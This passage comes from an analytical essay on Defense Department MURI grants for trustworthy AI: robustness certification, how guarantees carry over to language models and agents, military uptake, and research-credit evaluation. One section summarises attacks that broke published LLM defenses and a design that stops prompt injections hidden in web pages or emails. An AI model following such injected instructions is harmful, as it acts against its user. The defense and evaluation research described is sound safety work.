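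With a widely used detector, the method was provably correct on 91 percent of files against any change of up to 128 bytes. Cleverer attacks within that limit can't overturn the result, which is a big advance over defenses like distillation. But the proof doesn't cover larger changes, and an attacker can often add thousands of bytes to the end of a program without affecting how it runs.

Topcu's grant was scheduled to end around 2023, Koushanfar's in 2024, and Lee's and Baraniuk's in 2025. The two five-year grants from 2021 were due to end in 2026. Extensions are possible. None of these grants seems to have a public final report like the one Sastry's team wrote in 2002, so their full output is harder to count.

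### Large models and agents

Some of these guarantees carry over to today's AI systems better than others do, and model size is only part of the reason.

The control methods transfer least well to language models. They need a short list of numbers that describes the system, limits on how those numbers change, and a precise definition of which values are unsafe. All three are available for a drone, but none is available in usable form for a language model that manages someone's email. For example, nobody has an equation that defines when the model has given away a secret. Programs that prove properties of neural networks directly can handle some networks with millions of parameters, but large language models have thousands of times as many.

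The watermark carries over easily, because it only touches the last step, in which the model picks a token.

Prediction sets also work with a model of any size, but some tasks make them harder to use. Answering open-ended questions is harder than labeling photographs from a fixed list, because a question can have endless acceptable answers and someone has to judge which ones are acceptable. Agents are difficult because they take many actions in a row. If each step is right 95 percent of the time and errors are independent, a 50-step task goes entirely right about 8 percent of the time. To guarantee 95 percent for the whole task without assuming independence, each step needs a miss rate of at most 0.1 percent. Showing that with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 examples without a single miss, compared with 29 for a miss rate of 10 percent. Testing whole tasks avoids the need for such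 a low miss rate per step, but then each example is an entire task. An agent's actions also change the inputs it receives next, so examples collected before an update may no longer be representative.

Researchers have continued to break defenses that lack proofs, as they did with defensive distillation. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 recent defenses for language models. For most of these defenses, their developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

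The most promising approach I know of is to prove properties of the software around the model. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues did this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which deals with attackers who hide instructions for an agent in a web page or email. In their system, one model turns the user's request into a program before it receives any outside text. A second model reads the outside text but can't take actions. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses, such as sending a private file to an address from a stranger's email. The system completed 77 percent of tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent.

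This resembles the Berkeley group's approach to aircraft, which intervened only at the edge of the safe region. But it covers only the rules that someone has written, so an agent can still misread an email and give its user a wrong summary without breaking any of them.

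## Military use of the results, and how much credit belongs to MURI

Public records contain almost no cases of the US military using a trustworthy AI result from a MURI grant. Several other cases come close, but some involve civilian users and some are only loosely linked to MURI. The table ranks the evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | Cases from AI-related MURI grants |
|---|---|
| A fielded system, product or contract that names a MURI result | GraphLab, train patrols and crime prediction software, all with civilian users |
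| A later defense program that uses a MURI result | Carlini and Wagner's attack, in software that DARPA helped fund |
| New defense money for the same researchers | Tomlin in a DARPA program, Topcu in an Air Force center |
| A general statement of relevance | The 2014 review's claim that the Berkeley grant made military drones possible |

### Results that reached a named user

The strongest cases come from the Army Research Office's *ARO in Review 2017* (2018), an annual record of the research the office funds. Its chapter on network sciences lists three transfers from two MURI grants.

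Carlos Guestrin of the University of Washington and his students built GraphLab, a machine-learning tool, under a grant on how machines can reason from observations back to their causes. Guestrin founded a company to sell it, and Apple bought the company in 2016 for over $200 million, more than 25 times the value of a typical MURI grant.

The other two transfers came from a 2011 grant on game theory, led by Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California. Tambe's group planned patrols for the Los Angeles sheriff on trains that riders could board without showing a ticket. If a ticket costs $2 and the fine is $100, a rider who thinks only of money will pay once the chance of a check exceeds 2 percent. The patrols have to be random, because riders could learn a fixed timetable and pay only when a check is due. The Army Research Office reports that cheating fell by over half, but some of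 that drop may be due to the station gates, which the transit agency began locking in 2013.

Jeffrey Brantingham of UCLA, who worked on the same grant, started a company that sold crime prediction software to police departments. The Los Angeles police were a customer until 2020.

None of these three results is about trustworthy AI, and none went to the military. The same volume's chapter on computing lists two transfers to military organizations, but both came from smaller awards to single investigators. In one, an Air Force cyber unit in San Antonio received software in 2017 from Giovanni Vigna's group at UC Santa Barbara. The software runs each suspect program both in a simulated computer and on real hardware and compares the program's behavior, because some malware acts harmless when it detects that an analyst is watching it in the simulation.

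A handover of this kind would be strong evidence for MURI. Still, one year is a small sample, and four of the computing division's five active MURI grants, including the Johns Hopkins grant that funded information pursuit, had begun only in fiscal 2016 or 2017.

### Follow-on programs and centers

Research that succeeds at the basic stage often moves to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds more ambitious attempts to turn ideas into technology. In fiscal 2017 the Army Research Office's network sciences division managed $61.1 million, of which $43.3 million was DARPA's. The same officials can therefore pass ideas between MURI and DARPA without leaving a public record.

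DARPA started a program on explainable AI in 2017 and one on assured autonomy in 2018. Neither program can have grown out of MURI's first grant for verifiable learning, which began in April 2018. Older grants may have contributed more. Claire Tomlin worked on the 1996 Berkeley grant as a doctoral student, and the assured autonomy program later funded her further work on backward reachable sets. By then she was a leading figure in the field, so DARPA would probably have funded her regardless of who had paid for her early research.

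A third DARPA program, on defenses against adversarial attack, supported IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free collection of attacks and defenses for testing models. The toolbox includes Carlini and Wagner's attack, making this the clearest case of a Defense Department program using a MURI-supported robustness result. However, IBM had included the attack before DARPA's support began.

The link is weaker for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit reasoning, as the concept learner did. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) describes a neuro-symbolic program due to end with a live exercise in which an autonomous system carries out a whole reconnaissance mission. DARPA doesn't credit any earlier grant in that document, and the teams it names don't include MIT, where some of the concept learner's developers worked.

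The Air Force has also funded some of the same people through other grants. In May 2019, UT Austin (2019) announced that Topcu would join a new Air Force center on assured autonomy in contested environments, where an enemy may jam or falsify a system's information. The center received $2 million for two years, with options that could bring the total to $6 million over six years. One of Topcu's two tasks was "provably safe adaptation and learning in adversarial environments", which is close to the subject of his MURI grant. Three directorates of the Air Force Research Laboratory, including the one for munitions, were partners, so military engineers had direct access to the work.

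But the center opened only 13 months after the MURI grant began, too soon to be a response to the grant's results. More likely, the Air Force funded Topcu twice because it already thought well of him. It also supported a center on efficient and robust machine learning at the University of Wisconsin, with no stated link to MURI (Seversky, *AFRL Scientists & Engineers join University of Wisconsin teams*).

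The Laboratory-University Collaboration Initiative exists to connect military laboratories with MURI researchers and holders of a senior defense fellowship. It pays military scientists up to $200,000 a year for three years to work with them. The Department of Defense news page *The DOD Selects 2023-2024 Minerva-USIP Peace and Security Dissertation Fellows* lists 12 projects for 2023. Together they could cost up to $7.2 million, a little less than one MURI grant. The only project in the category for networks and AI uses neural networks to model coastal water. None of the 12 is about robustness, explainability or assured autonomy.

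### The department's own list of successes

When the Department of Defense announces new MURI grants, it usually mentions a few past achievements. Its *Fiscal Year 2023 Research Funding Awards* names new ways to detect landmines and research on cold atoms that could lead to better sensors. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Receive 2024 MURI Awards* repeats both. The 2026 release, as Newsroom America reported it, names three achievements from the 2014 review's list, including microcontact printing.

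None of these five achievements is in AI. That could mean few AI results have found users, or that the results are too recent or scattered for the department to name.

A list this short is weak evidence either way. Even if one MURI success in ten were in AI, five successes picked at random would include no AI result 59 percent of the time. The department also tends to cite old examples, such as microcontact printing, which came from a grant that ended in 1993. The Army Research Office expects military applications of its research to be "often 20-30 years away", which for a 2018 grant would mean 2038 or later.

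The long wait between research and use is a weaker excuse when the result is software, which can spread quickly. The Los Angeles patrols were in use within about six years of the start of Tambe's grant, and IBM's toolbox included Carlini and Wagner's attack within two years of the attack's publication.

It's more plausible that AI results spread in ways nobody records. A contractor can download an algorithm without telling anyone, whereas a company needs a license to use a patented fuel cell. The military may also keep some uses secret.

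Whitehair and Johnson (2026), in *Evaluating Defense Basic Research Portfolios Through Patent-Paper Linkages*, looked for patents that cite papers from 2010 to 2015 funded by the three service research offices or DARPA. Defense companies accounted for only about a quarter of this uptake, and the share was similar for all four agencies. Much of the benefit of defense research therefore seems to go to civilian firms, as it did with GraphLab. The analysis doesn't separate MURI grants from other funding, and it misses unpatented software.

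Both explanations probably hold, for different kinds of work. Attacks and other free software have spread without anyone crediting MURI. The control methods for damaged aircraft probably have few military users so far. Putting a new controller on a military aircraft takes years of testing and contracts, which would be easier to notice than the use of free software.

### Dividing the credit

Even when a result is widely used, it is hard to work out how much credit MURI deserves. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and lists four funders, including MURI. Full counting credits each funder with all 1,000, for a total of 4,000. If the four take equal shares, MURI gets 250. But equal shares give a funder that paid for one conference trip as much credit as one that paid three salaries, and funding acknowledgements rarely state amounts.

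Neither figure helps establish whether the work would have happened without the grant. Tambe's group had installed software for randomizing patrols at Los Angeles airport in 2007, four years before the MURI grant began. The group might have found other money and applied its work to the trains a year or two later than it did. In that case, MURI's contribution was the time saved and whatever the extra money improved. Citation counts can't measure either.

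### What better evaluations have done

The department has paid for more careful evaluations of other research programs, including Minerva, its program for university research in social science. The National Academies' *Research Supported by the Minerva Program* asked grant holders for their publications and divided each paper's citations by the average for similar papers in the same field. If similar papers average 10 citations, a paper with 19 scores 1.9.

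The median score for 125 Minerva papers was 1.9, and 85 of them scored above 1. The typical paper in any field scores below 1 because a few heavily cited papers pull up the average.

This method accounts for a paper's age and field, which the 2014 review's averages did not. Using the median also limits the influence of a few extreme cases. That mattered for Minerva, where one researcher reported 124 of the 333 non-peer-reviewed publications. To use the method for AI, evaluators would have to include conference papers, which the Minerva committee left out of its count of peer-reviewed work.

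But the comparison is with papers worldwide, so it doesn't show how much the grants added. The National Academies acknowledged that they had no valid comparison group. They also heard from security experts and defense staff that people were using the research less widely than they could, which citations alone would not have shown.

Another approach is to compare researchers with their own past. Belanich, Fedele and colleagues (2019), in *Review of Defense University Research Instrumentation Program (DURIP)*, did this for grants that pay for laboratory equipment. James Belanich, who had also led the 2014 review of MURI, and his team matched 2,291 grant holders to their publications and compared the five years before each person's first equipment grant with the five years from the grant onward. The number of papers crediting defense money rose by 100 percent, and the number crediting other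 known funders by 64 percent. Citations to these papers rose by 69 and 26 percent, respectively.

The 100 percent growth in defense-funded output is misleading on its own. Researchers often publish more as their careers advance, and Scopus, the database the team used, listed no funder for about three-quarters of the papers. Total output rose by only 26 percent, much less than either group with a known funder, so part of the apparent growth must come from better records of who paid. Comparing the two groups is more informative, since better records should affect both. Defense-funded output ended up about 22 percent higher than if it had grown by 64 percent, as the group with other known funders did (2.00 ÷ 1.64 ≈ 1.22).

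Even this gap may not be due to the equipment. Only researchers who already had defense grants could apply, and the department may have given the strongest of them more research money at the same time. Belanich and colleagues looked for a comparison group but gave up, partly because laboratories share equipment so widely that many people without a grant had benefited too. Sharing should be less of a problem when comparing MURI's winners with the teams that narrowly lost, because a losing team can't use the money that pays the winner's salaries.

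### Does MURI create fields?

The department's main argument for MURI is that the program has helped to "create and sustain new fields of inquiry", as Heidi Shyu, then its head of research and engineering, said in the 2023 announcement. The argument is somewhat persuasive, because five years of funding lets a team take on a problem that is not yet fashionable, and a shared grant brings together people who would otherwise publish in separate journals. The students may also go on to lead the field, as Tomlin did.

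A sceptic can reply that these fields began outside MURI. Researchers were holding workshops on hybrid systems before the 1996 grant. A group that included Google researchers described adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013, years before MURI had a grant with robust AI in its title. Program managers may choose a growing field because it already looks promising, and its later success then makes their grants look more important than they were.

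The evidence suggests that MURI did more to sustain trustworthy AI research than to create it. The Air Force was still awarding MURI grants on hybrid systems in 2023, 27 years after the Berkeley grant. Funders rarely support a field for that long, but this doesn't show that the field would have faded without the money.

The Army has tried to measure this kind of effect for one MURI grant, which funded research on materials a few atoms thick from 2011 to 2017. *Measuring the Impact of ARO Research Investments* (Augustyn, 2023) describes a statistic meant to estimate how much the funding itself advanced the field, in total or year by year. Only people with a Defense Department identity card can download the full report, so outsiders can't check whether the statistic separates the effect of the money from the effect of the researchers' talent. If it does, the Army could apply it to Lee's and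 Jha's grants.

### Interruptions in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the Trump administration paused about $175 million in federal money for the University of Pennsylvania, including Defense Department funds, and restored it that summer. It is unclear whether the pause affected Lee's MURI grant at Penn, which was due to end that year.

The 2026 round seems to have run late. The Department of Defense expected the new grants to start on 1 May but did not announce the winners until 29 October. Some teams may have started before the announcement.

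Minerva fared worse, despite its good evaluation. In March 2025 the department ended its funding for social science research and cancelled 91 studies.
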